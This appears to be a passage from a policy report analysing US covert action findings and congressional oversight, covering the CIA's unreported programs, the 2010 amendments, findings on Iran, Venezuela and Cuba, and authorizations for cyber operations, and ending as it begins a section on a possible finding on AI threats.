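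The law was less clear than Feinstein suggested, because before 2010 it did not define what made an undertaking significant enough to report. An agency that reported every idea its officers discussed would overwhelm the committees with plans that were never carried out. The CIA's position seems reasonable for a proposal with no people, money or target.

Not telling Congress became harder to defend once the CIA was spending money and hiring contractors, since the committees were supposed to hear about significant activities in advance. The claim that the program was not a covert action is also hard to accept, because the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources described it as an attempt to carry out Bush's 2001 finding, and its purpose was to kill people abroad in secret.

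Cheney's reported instruction weakens the defense further, because the CIA would not need an order from the vice president to leave out something trivial. But an Associated Press report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Cheney told CIA not to discuss secret counter terror program* says that he told the agency not to discuss the program with Congress "yet", so he may have expected a briefing once the plan was ready. Even so, section 3093 gives the vice president no part in deciding what Congress hears. If secrecy was vital, Bush could have limited notice to the Gang of Eight, but the CIA told none of them.

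The CIA probably should have told the committees by 2004 or 2005, though a lawyer could have defended its silence in good faith. Panetta rejected the view that the program was too undeveloped to report, according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station. The proposed training would have removed any doubt that the CIA had to report the program, and Panetta went to Congress before it began.

### The 2010 amendments

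Congress rewrote parts of the covert action law the year after Panetta's disclosure, but the dates make it doubtful that the six factors for deciding whether an undertaking is significant were a response to it.

Reyes introduced the House bill on June 4, 2009, almost three weeks before Panetta learned of the program. The committee sent an amended version to the full House on June 26, two days after his briefing. That version already defined "significant undertaking", with a list much like the one now in the law. In the accompanying report, the House Intelligence Committee (2009) explained the change without mentioning the program, complaining that over the previous eight years the executive branch had kept controversial programs from most committee members. That complaint was about briefings limited to a few leaders, whereas the CIA had briefed nobody in Congress about the teams. The committee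 could have written the definition in two days, but it seems much more likely that work on it had already begun.

The House committee also wanted to take away the president's power to limit notice to the Gang of Eight and let each intelligence committee write its own rules for restricted briefings. On July 8 the White House said that the president's advisers would recommend a veto if this provision stayed in the bill. The Senate committee kept the Gang of Eight in its own bill but tightened other reporting rules. Cumming (2010) reports in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* that the director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, threatened to recommend a veto of that bill too.

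The House passed its bill in February 2010 by 235 votes to 168. Pelosi then negotiated a compromise with the Senate and the administration. The Congressional Record (2010) describes the compromise's notification rules as similar to those the Senate passed in 2009. Obama signed the act on October 7, 2010.

The compromise weakened the House's definition. The committee had meant to set conditions under which the president would have to inform Congress. The final law only requires him to consider whether those conditions are present. It also changed the first condition from the potential for loss of life to a "significant risk" of it.

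According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the 2010 act also began requiring written notice of significant undertakings. The committees gained the right to ask for the legal basis of a covert action, and the president must now record which members received each notice and when. A written record would have made it easier to establish who knew what about waterboarding, which Pelosi and the CIA were still arguing about in 2009.

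One of the House committee's better proposals, left out of section 3093, would have required the CIA's inspector general to audit every covert action at least once every three years and send the results to the committees. An audit in 2004 or 2007 might well have uncovered the plan for teams, regardless of what the agency's managers thought they had to report.

The only direct link between the disclosure and the act comes from a later investigation. In July 2009 Reyes announced an inquiry into how the intelligence agencies informed Congress, and Panetta's program was one of its subjects. The House Intelligence Committee examined 16 cases from three administrations in which Congress had not received complete, timely and accurate information. Its report is classified. Reyes said in the committee's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010) that several of the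 committee's recommendations, "including Gang of Eight reform", had largely become law in October. He did not mention the six factors, and the committee finished its report six weeks after Obama signed the act. The episode may have helped Reyes and his colleagues argue for stronger rules, but the public record doesn't show that it led to the six factors.

The six factors would not clearly have settled the dispute over the teams either. Training people to kill does not itself carry much risk of loss of life, so a lawyer could argue that the first factor applied only when a team was about to leave. Another factor is whether a step requires an expansion of existing authorities. The 2001 memorandum already allowed the CIA to kill al Qaeda leaders, so this step probably required none, and in general a broader finding makes that factor less likely to apply. The risk of diplomatic damage is the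 best argument for notice, at least once the training was going to cross borders. But a president can weigh that risk only if someone tells him about the program, and the CIA's own director did not hear of this one for four months.

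## Findings aimed at one country: Iran, Venezuela and Cuba

A president can avoid another worldwide memorandum by naming a single country in the finding. That settles where the CIA may act, but not what it should achieve there or how much force it may use. The findings on Iran reported in the 2000s had limited aims at first, but American operations gradually shifted toward weakening or even replacing the country's government. The texts of the findings on Iran, Venezuela and Cuba are secret, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials speaking to journalists.

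### Iran: from the bomb to the government

By May 2007 the CIA had a finding on nuclear proliferation that allowed it to use deadly force. The only public evidence is one sentence in an ABC News article, which Representative Jim McDermott submitted to the Congressional Record (2007). ABC News did not say when a president had signed the finding or whether it named Iran. Presidents had already added weapons of mass destruction to their worldwide findings, so this one may have covered any country that sought nuclear weapons.

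The best public evidence of a finding on Iranian influence concerns Lebanon. In January 2007 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Bush had authorized covert action against Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese movement. The CIA could give money and logistical help to Lebanon's prime minister but not kill anyone. Government sources told *The American Prospect* that the report was credible.

Neither description mentions changing the government in Tehran, although the full texts might. According to the Prospect, Iran hawks at the Pentagon had drafted a directive more than two years earlier that would have authorized everything short of direct war to destabilize Iran.

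The ABC article mainly reported that Bush had signed another "nonlethal" finding, this one aimed at Iran itself. The CIA planned to spread propaganda and disinformation and to manipulate Iran's currency and international financial transactions. Officials said the plan was meant to make Iran stop enriching uranium and helping insurgents in Iraq, but the article's sources also called it an operation to destabilize the Iranian government.

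These two accounts of the purpose can be reconciled, because a collapsing currency gives a government more reason to bargain over its nuclear program and also makes it more likely to fall. An official who wants an agreement and a colleague who wants a revolution can therefore support the same operation. They don't have to settle their disagreement until Iran makes an offer, and by then the CIA may have spent years weakening the Iranian government.

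### The escalation of late 2007

In the summer of 2008, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* that congressional leaders had agreed in late 2007 to fund a much larger program, for which Bush had requested up to $400 million in a highly classified finding. According to Reuters, a person familiar with the text told Hersh that it concerned Iran's nuclear ambitions and "trying to undermine the government through regime change". If that is accurate, regime change had become an explicit purpose.

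The finding also permitted more force. Hersh said in a 2008 Fresh Air interview, *Seymour Hersh On Covert Operations In Iran*, that it allowed "defensive lethal" activity, whereas the one ABC News described in May had ruled out deadly force. It isn't clear whether Bush amended the earlier finding or signed a separate one. VOA, summarizing the *New Yorker* article, says the new measures expanded the "scale and scope" of existing operations, which would fit an amendment.

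This expansion followed the legal procedure. The president signed a document and the Gang of Eight received it. But Hersh says that the leaders never met to discuss it, and that a senior member told him they paid little attention to such notices. Hersh describes the leaders as approving the finding, but Congress could refuse only the money.

Two senior Democrats with influence over defense spending, David Obey and John Murtha, were troubled by the phrase "defensive lethal" and could not find out what it covered, partly because the program mixed CIA officers with military commandos. According to Hersh, commandos were entering Iran with a list of targets from Vice President Cheney's office, but they lacked language skills and needed the CIA's help. The agency's lawyers, wary after the trouble over interrogation, insisted on a finding before it helped.

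In the Pentagon's view, the commandos did not need a finding. FAS's *Covert Action Policy May Need Updating, Says CRS* (2006) describes the Defense Department's position that its clandestine operations require neither a finding nor the accompanying notice to Congress. A member who read the Iran finding could therefore have learned about the CIA's help with the raids but little about the raids themselves, and limiting a finding to one country does not solve this problem.

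Hersh's account rests mainly on unnamed sources, and the White House declined to comment on it. An unnamed official mocked his "quarterly articles" on Iran, according to Fox News, but that remark falls short of a denial. ABC's earlier report makes the existence of a covert program more believable, and Obey said on the record that he did not know what was going on. Hersh's further claim, that the administration hoped to provoke Iran into a response that would justify an attack, is harder to verify. He acknowledged that nobody had told him American operations were behind the recent bombings and shootings in Iran.

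### Old findings under a new president

The expansion in Trump's first term depended partly on how officials read existing findings. The main source is Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020), written by the lead reporter on a Yahoo News investigation published the same day. Former officials told him that the CIA already had more legal room to act against Iran than against America's other main adversaries. They said a "capacious interpretation" of those older authorities, along with the 2018 cyber finding, had contributed to Trump's "maximum pressure" campaign. The CIA carried out disruptive cyberattacks on Iranian infrastructure throughout his term.

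Some senior officials saw the campaign as "regime destabilization". They wanted to weaken Iran until it withdrew from the rest of the region, and hoped that its government would collapse. A former senior official said that Trump would have welcomed a deal to dismantle the nuclear program, while others in his administration pursued "soft" regime change.

If this account is right, some officials were using old findings to go further than the sitting president wanted. They could have defended this by arguing that anything that weakened Iran's government also slowed the nuclear program it ran. The argument isn't absurd, since a determined government will replace sabotaged equipment. But by the same reasoning, a finding on missile sales, support for terrorism or almost any other complaint about a foreign government could justify bringing that government down.

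Reagan's 1987 directive dealt with this problem by keeping new purposes out of a Memorandum of Notification (MON). Under section 3093, officials who believe they are still pursuing the old purpose have no reason to report a change. A finding could prevent this by stating what the CIA must not try to achieve. One sentence ruling out operations to bring down Iran's government would have forced advocates of "soft" regime change to ask the president for a new decision.

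### Arming the Kurds in 2026

The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Three days later, Bertrand, Treene and colleagues reported in *CIA working to arm Kurdish forces to spark uprising in Iran* (2026) that the CIA was trying to arm Iranian Kurdish groups based in Iraq. One idea was that Kurdish fighters would tie down Iran's security forces so that unarmed people in the cities could protest without being massacred. Another was to seize territory in northern Iran as a buffer zone for Israel.

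The CIA declined to comment. One of CNN's sources and a senior Kurdish official in Iraq said the agency's support for the groups had begun several months before the war. In June, i24NEWS's *Mossad and CIA covert operation armed Kurdish militias to topple Iranian regime* (2026) relayed a report that Trump, under pressure from Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, had called off a joint effort with Israel to supply weapons seized from Hamas and Hezbollah.

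The government has not said which finding, if any, covered this work. In *Covert action and 'outreach' for alternate leaders in Iran*, two former senior officials told Ingber they were certain Trump had signed one. They may have been inferring this from the law, since secretly arming rebels to start an uprising clearly requires a finding. Trump could also have relied on an old one. If Bush's finding of late 2007 was still in force, and if it permitted regime change as Hersh's source said, it might have covered weapons for the Kurds more than 18 years later. Around the time of that finding, Hersh mentioned American money for Kurdish dissidents.

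Even under an old finding, the government would have had to notify Congress, because arming a rebellion carries an obvious risk of loss of life. Ansari, a member of the House, wrote to ask how the government would keep the weapons out of the wrong hands and whether it had considered the danger of civil war. The intelligence committees can ask such questions in secret before an operation begins, but most members of Congress can't ask them until the operation leaks.

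Trump, rather than the CIA, was the driving force here. He personally telephoned the leader of one of the Kurdish parties. CIA director John Ratcliffe had reportedly called options for regime change in Iran "farcical", according to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*. That fits Daugherty's observation that the White House asks for changes to covert programs more often than the CIA does. Requiring the president to approve every new purpose helps stop officials from exceeding his wishes, but it won't restrain a president who wants the new purpose himself.

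The open war was subject to the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president who sends the armed forces into hostilities to stop after 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. On May 1, Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on April 7, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Democrats replied that the American naval blockade was itself a form of hostilities.

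The dispute shows how easily a president can avoid a deadline by argument, but Trump at least had to make the argument publicly. He faced no such deadline for the CIA's work with the Kurds. Common Dreams' *The Third Door*, an opinion essay, points out that case officers are not "armed forces", so the president can use them to pursue the same aim in the same country without triggering the deadline. That difference is part of the argument for making findings expire automatically.

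### What Trump authorized in Venezuela

The finding on Venezuela became public unusually fast. On October 15, 2025, the *New York Times* cited American officials who said that Trump had secretly authorized covert action there. He had approved the finding in recent weeks, wrote Delgado in the *Miami Herald*. According to the officials, the CIA could:

- carry out lethal operations in Venezuela;
- conduct a range of operations elsewhere in the Caribbean;
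- act alone or together with a larger military operation.

TRT World, which relayed these terms, added that nobody outside the government knew whether the CIA had begun any missions or whether the finding was a precaution.

Trump confirmed the authorization's existence the same day, but its reported terms come from anonymous sources. Castanet's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela* quotes him as saying he authorized the operations because Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and drugs were arriving from there by sea. He would not say whether the CIA could act against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

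The finding concerned one country but applied across the region, like Reagan's 1981 finding on Nicaragua, whose scope was "Central America." Its stated purpose also revealed about as little as Reagan's talk of arms shipments had. Delgado describes the finding as part of an effort to oust Maduro, and Trump had reportedly ended talks with Maduro out of frustration that he would not give up power. If removing Maduro was an aim from the beginning, the purpose did not grow, and the public heard a narrower version of it.

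The program probably remained covert after Trump's confirmation, because he could still intend to conceal the American role in each operation. But the confirmation let members of Congress outside the intelligence committees discuss the program openly. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that Americans deserved to know whether the administration was pursuing regime change.

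### The dock, the boats and Maduro's capture

Much of the American campaign against Venezuela did not depend on the finding, which could neither justify nor limit the military's strikes on boats. The strikes began in early September and had killed 27 people by the time the finding became public. The administration justified them by claiming that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, whose members it called unlawful combatants. Members of both parties objected that Trump was effectively going to war without asking Congress, and human rights groups called the strikes illegal killings.

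| Action | Who carried it out | Apparent authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on boats, from September 2025 | The military | Military power, based on the claimed armed conflict | Official |
| Strike on a dock, December 24, 2025 | The CIA | Probably the finding | Anonymous officials, with hints from Trump |
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | The military | An open operation, for which no finding is needed | Official, but the CIA's part is unclear |

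The dock strike is the operation most likely to have been carried out under the finding. A government official told The Intercept (2025) that a CIA drone had hit a dock that officials believed was used by the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The dock was empty and nobody died. AP (2025) confirmed the CIA's role through two other unnamed people and called the strike the first known direct operation on Venezuelan soil since the campaign began. Trump had already boasted on the radio of knocking out a "big facility where ships come from", without mentioning the CIA.

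The Washington Examiner's *CIA reportedly behind first land strikes in Venezuela* treats the strike as the first evidence of the lethal program Trump had ordered. The inference is reasonable because the CIA would need a finding for a secret attack and had reportedly just received one. The target also fits one of the reasons Trump gave for the program.

The military's role in the attack is disputed. News reports said that special operations forces had supplied intelligence for it, but their spokesperson denied this to The Washington Times (2025). Common Dreams noted that the *New York Times* could not establish whether the drone belonged to the CIA or the military. Who owned the drone probably makes little legal difference. A finding that lets the CIA work alongside the military presumably already names the Defense Department, so the military could have lent the drone without a new decision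 by the president.

In January 2026, within about three months of the finding's disclosure, American forces captured Maduro in a raid called Operation Absolute Resolve. The reported finding could have covered secret CIA help with the raid, such as sabotage. But the United States removed Maduro mainly with its military, which acted openly, and tracking his movements would have been intelligence collection, which needs no finding. So the capture isn't good evidence that a limited covert program expanded beyond its limits.

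### The task force on Cuba

On August 5, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly set up a task force for Cuba. According to people briefed on the plan, the CIA wants to put more pressure on Cuba's government to make the economic, political and leadership changes that Trump demands. The CIA declined to comment. The San Juan Daily Star carries the article as *CIA sets up secret Cuba task force as Trump pressures Havana*.

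Turan (2026) reports in *CIA establishes secret Cuba task force to increase pressure on Havana* that the task force brings together case officers, analysts, cyber specialists and experts in covert influence. Its mandate is to divide Cuba's political elite, in the hope that officials more open to Trump's demands will replace those Washington considers anti-American. The *Times* called this "regime alteration rather than regime change", as quoted in The Nation's *The CIA Targets Cuba… Again*. The distinction is thin, because someone who loses office after a foreign intelligence service turns his colleagues against him has been overthrown, even if the ruling party survives.

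Nobody has publicly confirmed that Trump signed a finding for Cuba. The CIA can create a task force, hire staff and recruit spies without one, but it needs a finding before it secretly tries to influence who governs the country, as the reported mandate describes. Either Trump has signed one, or an older finding covers the work, or the CIA has so far only prepared for it.

Il Foglio's *The CIA has set up a task force for Cuba* (2026) says that the unit has no authority for lethal operations and that, unlike the CIA in the Bay of Pigs era, it cannot rely on organized Cuban partners. Only the lack of lethal authority is clearly a restriction. The other limit seems to be a shortage of allies, which the CIA could try to remedy, though Cuban counterintelligence would make that difficult. Small Wars Journal's *CIA’s New Cuba Task Force* (2026) calls Cuban counterintelligence incredibly effective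 and says the agency has struggled for decades to keep a foothold on the island.

The restriction on killing matters more, but Trump can lift it. *The Third Door* notes that the president can reportedly change the task force's authorities at any time. If the restriction is in a finding, he would have to sign an MON and notify Congress. If the finding already permits lethal action and only the CIA's internal instructions forbid it, he would not have to amend the finding, but Congress should still receive notice before a lethal operation because of the risk to life.

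The CIA's first task force on Cuba, created in early 1960, shows how quickly such a unit can change. At its first meeting, the head of the agency's Western Hemisphere division warned that Fidel Castro had overwhelming popular support, and that only force would remove the government unless its leaders could be "eliminated in one package". The group's plans grew into the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. The case shows why officials who begin by looking for divisions in a government may ask for more force if they find none. It doesn't show how well the present rules would hold, because no finding was required then.

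A senior CIA officer later proposed a "pincers strategy" to bring down the Cuban government, according to records in the National Security Archive's *The CIA's Covert Playbook in Cuba* (2026). *The Third Door* cites the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, who counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Only 25 of them put an American-backed client in power, and the targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards. These figures can't prove that the attempts caused the violence, since the CIA may have chosen countries that were already unstable. But they are a good reason for the committees to ask now what the task force will do if Cuba's leaders stay united.

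## The 2018 finding on CIA cyber operations

In 2018 President Trump reportedly signed a finding that let the CIA carry out disruptive cyber operations against at least four countries and approve many of them itself. It is the clearest public example of a capability finding, which covers a method rather than a single country, unlike the findings on Iran and Venezuela.

The public account of the finding comes from unnamed former officials who spoke to Yahoo News for an investigation published on July 15, 2020. Other articles mostly repeat that investigation, so they don't confirm it independently. Chesney (2020), in *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace*, found the story unsurprising because the government had already acknowledged that Trump wanted other agencies to screen cyber operations less. That acknowledgment makes the finding's existence quite believable, but it supports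 the details less strongly.

### A method without a single aim

According to Axios, the finding's new powers covered cyber operations with effects in the real world, such as destroying an adversary's infrastructure or exposing the secrets of a rival intelligence service. The CIA does not need a finding to hack for the purpose of collecting intelligence. The agency had wanted the new powers since the George W. Bush administration.

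The secret text may well list objectives to satisfy section 3093, such as deterring attacks on American networks. But the terms former officials described are about methods and targets, not a result the CIA should achieve. The finding might cover, for example, leaking the names of Iranian spies, wiping a Russian bank's records and shutting down a North Korean factory, even though each operation would serve a different policy.

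The finding's breadth makes oversight harder. When a finding authorizes the CIA to stop arms shipments, members of Congress can ask whether the shipments have stopped, and argue for ending the program once they have. They can't judge whether "cyber operations" have succeeded without first learning what each one was for. *Covert Action and Cyber Operations*, an update to a law school casebook, raises the question of how Congress can oversee a finding that identifies "neither an enemy nor a set of objectives". The lack of objectives is a fair worry, but saying that the finding identifies no enemy is too harsh, since the same passage names Russia, China and North Korea as targets.

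Cyber operations also vary widely in how much harm they do. Yahoo reported a rule change that removed or weakened a ban on operations that might damage critical infrastructure, such as petrochemical plants, where an attack could kill workers. Chesney doubts that the finding gives the CIA unlimited authority. He suggests that it may only let the agency put its tools in place for use if an adversary attacks American infrastructure first. Yahoo reported that some operations had physical effects, but did not claim that any of them hit an adversary's civilian critical infrastructure.

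### Who decides, and against whom

Under Obama and well into Trump's first term, the CIA had to take each proposed cyber operation through the National Security Council (NSC). Officials could discuss a proposal for months or even years. After Trump signed the finding, an operation could go "from idea to approval in weeks", a former official said, and many proposals bypassed the NSC. Another former official said Trump wanted decisions made at the lowest level possible.

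The NSC process gives other departments a chance to object, which matters when the CIA proposes to attack a bank. According to Axios, earlier administrations would not wipe or leak a foreign bank's data, because foreign governments might retaliate against American banks. Treasury officials opposed such attacks especially strongly. The 2018 finding loosened the restrictions. CIA officers may know a great deal about an Iranian bank, but they are not responsible for keeping the American banking system running. If a proposal never leaves the agency, the Treasury may not hear of it in time to object.

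The finding named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Gizmodo's *Trump Gave CIA Free Rein in Cyberspace* reports that a former official told Yahoo the government could interpret it to cover other countries too. Yahoo's investigation did not explain what would bring another country or group under the finding. If the test is something like "any country that attacks American networks", the finding would apply almost worldwide.

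Former officials also said the finding lowered the standard of proof for attacking media organizations, charities, religious institutions or other private bodies that the CIA suspects of secretly working for a hostile intelligence service. According to Gizmodo, the finding significantly cut back the vetting the CIA used to confirm such links.

There is a reasonable argument for this change, because intelligence services do hide behind respectable organizations and a very strict standard would let them do so safely. But a lower standard will put more innocent groups at risk. A newspaper that loses its files in a mistaken attack probably can't complain to anyone, because it doesn't know who attacked it. After 2001 the CIA wrongly detained at least 26 people under a standard that nobody outside the agency had to apply. The cyber finding seems to have the same lack of outside checking and a lower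 standard.

### The reported operations

The CIA used the finding to carry out at least a dozen operations that had been on its wish list, according to the Yahoo investigation. They included what former officials called "hack-and-dump" operations, in which hackers steal private data and leak it to journalists or post it online under a false identity. Russian intelligence had done this to the Democratic National Committee in 2016. The CIA released Russian and Iranian material this way, the former officials said.

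Gizmodo mentions two leaks from 2019 that exposed Iranian intelligence officers and banks tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Yahoo hinted that the CIA was responsible for them.

Chesney points out that the investigation identified no notable failures or abuses, and did not claim that the CIA had broken American law. This is only mildly reassuring, because the finding was about two years old and a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't easily report an abuse. An adversary might also wait before retaliating, or retaliate in a way that nobody connects with the original attack.

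The number of operations weakens the case for leaving approval to the CIA. A dozen in two years is one every two months, and the president's senior advisers could surely have considered that many. The CIA may have prepared many more proposals than it carried out, and the true number of operations may be higher. But nothing in the public account suggests there were too many cases for anyone outside the agency to review.

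### Needed reform or lost control

Supporters of the change thought it was overdue. Some former officials called it part of a natural evolution in policy and thought a Democratic administration would have granted many of the same powers. Chesney thinks the extraordinary length of some reviews strongly suggests a change was needed.

They have a stronger case on speed than the critics of Clinton's memoranda did, since some cyber proposals waited more than a year. Hackers can lose access to a computer overnight when its owner updates the software or changes a password, so a long review can end an operation even if no one rejects it.

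Robert Eatinger, a former senior CIA lawyer, warned of a loss of control by civilians outside the agency. The CIA is itself a civilian body, so the concern is that the people who plan an operation and want to carry it out now also decide whether it should happen. Some former officials had complained that the agency's cyber operations lacked transparency even when the NSC reviewed them. World Politics Review's *Don’t Rush to Judge the CIA’s Covert Cyber Offensive* took a more patient view of the disclosure, but conceded that the results had not always been good when presidents granted the CIA's wishes, citing interrogation and drone strikes.

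Reviews that last a year are too slow, but the government could have shortened them without removing the reviewers. For example, the NSC could have had three weeks to object before the CIA could go ahead, and approval would still have come "in weeks". The better explanation for bypassing the NSC is that its members sometimes said no. A former official said of the old proposals to attack banks that "cooler heads had always prevailed", so in that case the delay reflected a real disagreement about risk.

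Taking the NSC out also makes agencies more likely to interfere with each other's operations. The CIA and the military's Cyber Command may both have hidden access to the same foreign network, and an attack by one can expose the other's access. Somebody outside both organizations has to notice the conflict and decide whose operation matters more.

Congress should still receive written notice of the riskiest operations. Leaking a Russian bank's records would probably qualify because it would foreseeably damage diplomatic relations if the American role became known.

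### After Trump's first term

Nothing public shows whether President Biden kept, narrowed or cancelled the finding. If he did nothing, it stayed in force. Biden's officials looked for ways to tighten the military's cyber rules, so they may have reconsidered the CIA's too.

Recent news about the CIA suggests more cyber operations but does not mention the finding. In October 2025 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, made its Center for Cyber Intelligence a full mission center. The center's leaders now report directly to him, and it gets priority for staff and money, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. The center is known for hacking that can require recruiting an agent or sending an officer somewhere dangerous to get access.

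At his confirmation hearing, Ratcliffe said he wanted the tools "to go on offense", but that using them would be "a policy decision for others to make". This seems to conflict with the claim that the CIA now approves many operations itself. He may have meant only that the president sets the general policy, or he may have been describing tighter rules than those of 2018, but one remark at a hearing isn't enough to tell which.

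In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber intelligence had helped special operations forces find and seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, as Otto (2026) reports in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*. His statement shows how important the agency's hackers have become, but it is not evidence about the 2018 finding, which did not concern intelligence collection.

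### Two other authorizations for cyber operations

Two presidential memoranda also cover cyber operations but are not findings. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), also from 2018, governs the military's cyber operations. The other, which Trump signed on August 12, 2026, lets private American companies hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision.

| | 2018 finding, as reported | NSPM-13 | August 2026 memorandum |
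|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates | The CIA | The military | Private companies, supervised by the Justice or Homeland Security department |
| Against whom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and possibly others | Not public | Foreign criminal groups |
| Who approves an operation | Often the CIA | The secretary of defense, within delegated limits | Justice or Homeland Security officials, in writing |
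| Limit on harm | Not public | Not public | These officials cannot approve likely deaths, serious injuries or uses of force |
| Text | Secret | Secret | Public, with a secret annex |

### NSPM-13

Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, gives the main official description of NSPM-13 in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). He explained that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. John Bolton promoted it as Trump's national security adviser because he thought the old approval process was "frozen solid".

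In a defense law for fiscal year 2019, Congress made clear that secret military operations in cyberspace generally count as traditional military activity and not as covert action, so they don't need a finding. The CIA may therefore need a finding to disable a foreign server when Cyber Command could do the same thing without one.

Congress waited longer for NSPM-13 than the law allows for most findings. MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy* reports that lawmakers did not see it for over a year after it took effect. When Representative Jim Langevin read it, he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His reaction suggests that press reports can be a poor guide to secret documents. The 2018 finding could also contain safeguards that nobody has described, but Congress needed that reassurance before the operations began.

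Ney says the military's lawyers ask where the target of a proposed operation is, what it is used for, how the military would get in and which civilians might be affected. They also consider whether the damage would count as a use of force if a missile had caused it. These are good questions, but the lawyers work for the department that wants to carry out the operation.

Diplomats also wanted a say. American hackers often must go through privately owned computers in countries that have no part in the dispute. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, warned that such a country might think the United States had violated its sovereignty, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*. The original NSPM-13 largely prevented the State Department from telling these countries about the operations.

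In November 2022 Biden received a revised version for his approval. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* explains that the Pentagon kept the key parts of its powers. But it would have to send details of its plans to the White House well in advance, and other agencies could challenge an operation through a "documented dispute resolution process".

This is a sensible compromise, and something similar could work for the CIA. Other departments would not have to approve every operation, but they would hear about each one early enough to object, and someone above both sides could settle any dispute. The compromise is also fragile. Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reports that, in December 2025, people familiar with the second Trump administration's plans said it would re-examine NSPM-13.

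### The August 2026 memorandum on private companies

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the most recent of the three documents, has the tightest published rules. It creates a program in which vetted companies may break into, spy on and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. The program's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts.

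The government therefore seems to require more paperwork for an attack on a gang of online fraudsters than for one on China or Russia, though the CIA may have strict unpublished internal rules. Attacking either country is riskier, because a criminal gang cannot retaliate with an army or nuclear weapons.

The directors may not approve an operation with "Critical Outcomes", meaning one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. It is unclear from the public text whether a more senior official could. Because the definition covers only "likely" outcomes, the directors could still approve an operation with a smaller but real chance of killing someone.

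The list of Critical Outcomes does not include financial damage. If a criminal group moved its money through a foreign payment company, wiping that company's records would probably not be a Critical Outcome, even if many innocent customers lost their savings. Yet it could provoke the kind of retaliation that worried the Treasury when the CIA proposed attacking banks. A limit on death and injury is clear and worth having, but cyber operations can do great harm without physically hurting anyone.

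During an operation, a company that exceeds the approved limits, such as by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and notify the government. If it comes to believe that an approved operation may have Critical Outcomes, the public text requires it only to give notice immediately. Presumably an official would then call off the operation, but it would be safer to require the company to stop before consulting the government.

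Written approval could become routine if the program grows. Companies may contract with other businesses for information about threats, then propose operations based on it. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the program is a potential boon for victims of cyberattacks and a substantial market for security companies. Companies that profit from operations have a reason to propose many of them. The memorandum also calls for standard templates and automation to streamline the work. None of this is improper, but a director will read each package less carefully when signing fifty a week instead of two.

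The program excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group does neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise, which makes more groups eligible as targets. If officials are unsure whether Russian hackers work for the Russian state, they can treat them as ordinary criminals and let a company attack them. The 2018 finding also gives officials more freedom to act when a target's ties to a government are uncertain, because it reportedly lets the CIA attack an organization on weaker evidence that it works for a foreign state.

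Congress has no stated role in the program. The directors must produce an annual report, but it goes to two White House officials. The intelligence committees may not receive notice either, because the memorandum presents the operations as part of federal law enforcement, and traditional law enforcement needs no finding. It is debatable whether paying companies to break into computers abroad counts as traditional law enforcement. The detailed procedures, which the directors must write by October 11, 2026, may answer some of these questions, although they have to conform to the secret annex.

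## How a standing finding on AI threats would work

As of early December 2026, no news organization appears to have reported a presidential finding on threats from artificial intelligence (AI). One could exist in secret, but there is no public evidence of one, so the case is hypothetical for now.

The CIA might not need a new finding for some operations. If the reports about the 2018 cyber finding are right and that finding is still in force, the agency can already attack computers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including some that train AI models. A finding on AI would add other countries and methods besides hacking.

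### Why a president might sign one

CIA director John Ratcliffe said on June 30, 2026, that the most advanced AI models had capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* treats the remark as a tacit defense of the Trump administration's controls on American models. On June 12 the government had forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models by placing an export control on them. Ratcliffe also accused America's adversaries of trying to steal and manipulate American technology. Anyone drafting a finding on AI threats could use his comparison to cite the worldwide findings on weapons of mass destruction as a precedent.

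On October 4, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates federal policy on AI. Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" in an interview the month before, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations.

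Much of this work looks like ordinary domestic policy. The force's other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Trump wants it to deal with consumer groups and religious organizations. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new job as leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

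The Justice Department created its own task force in an October 13 memorandum. One of the task force's aims is to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and the groups they sponsor, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

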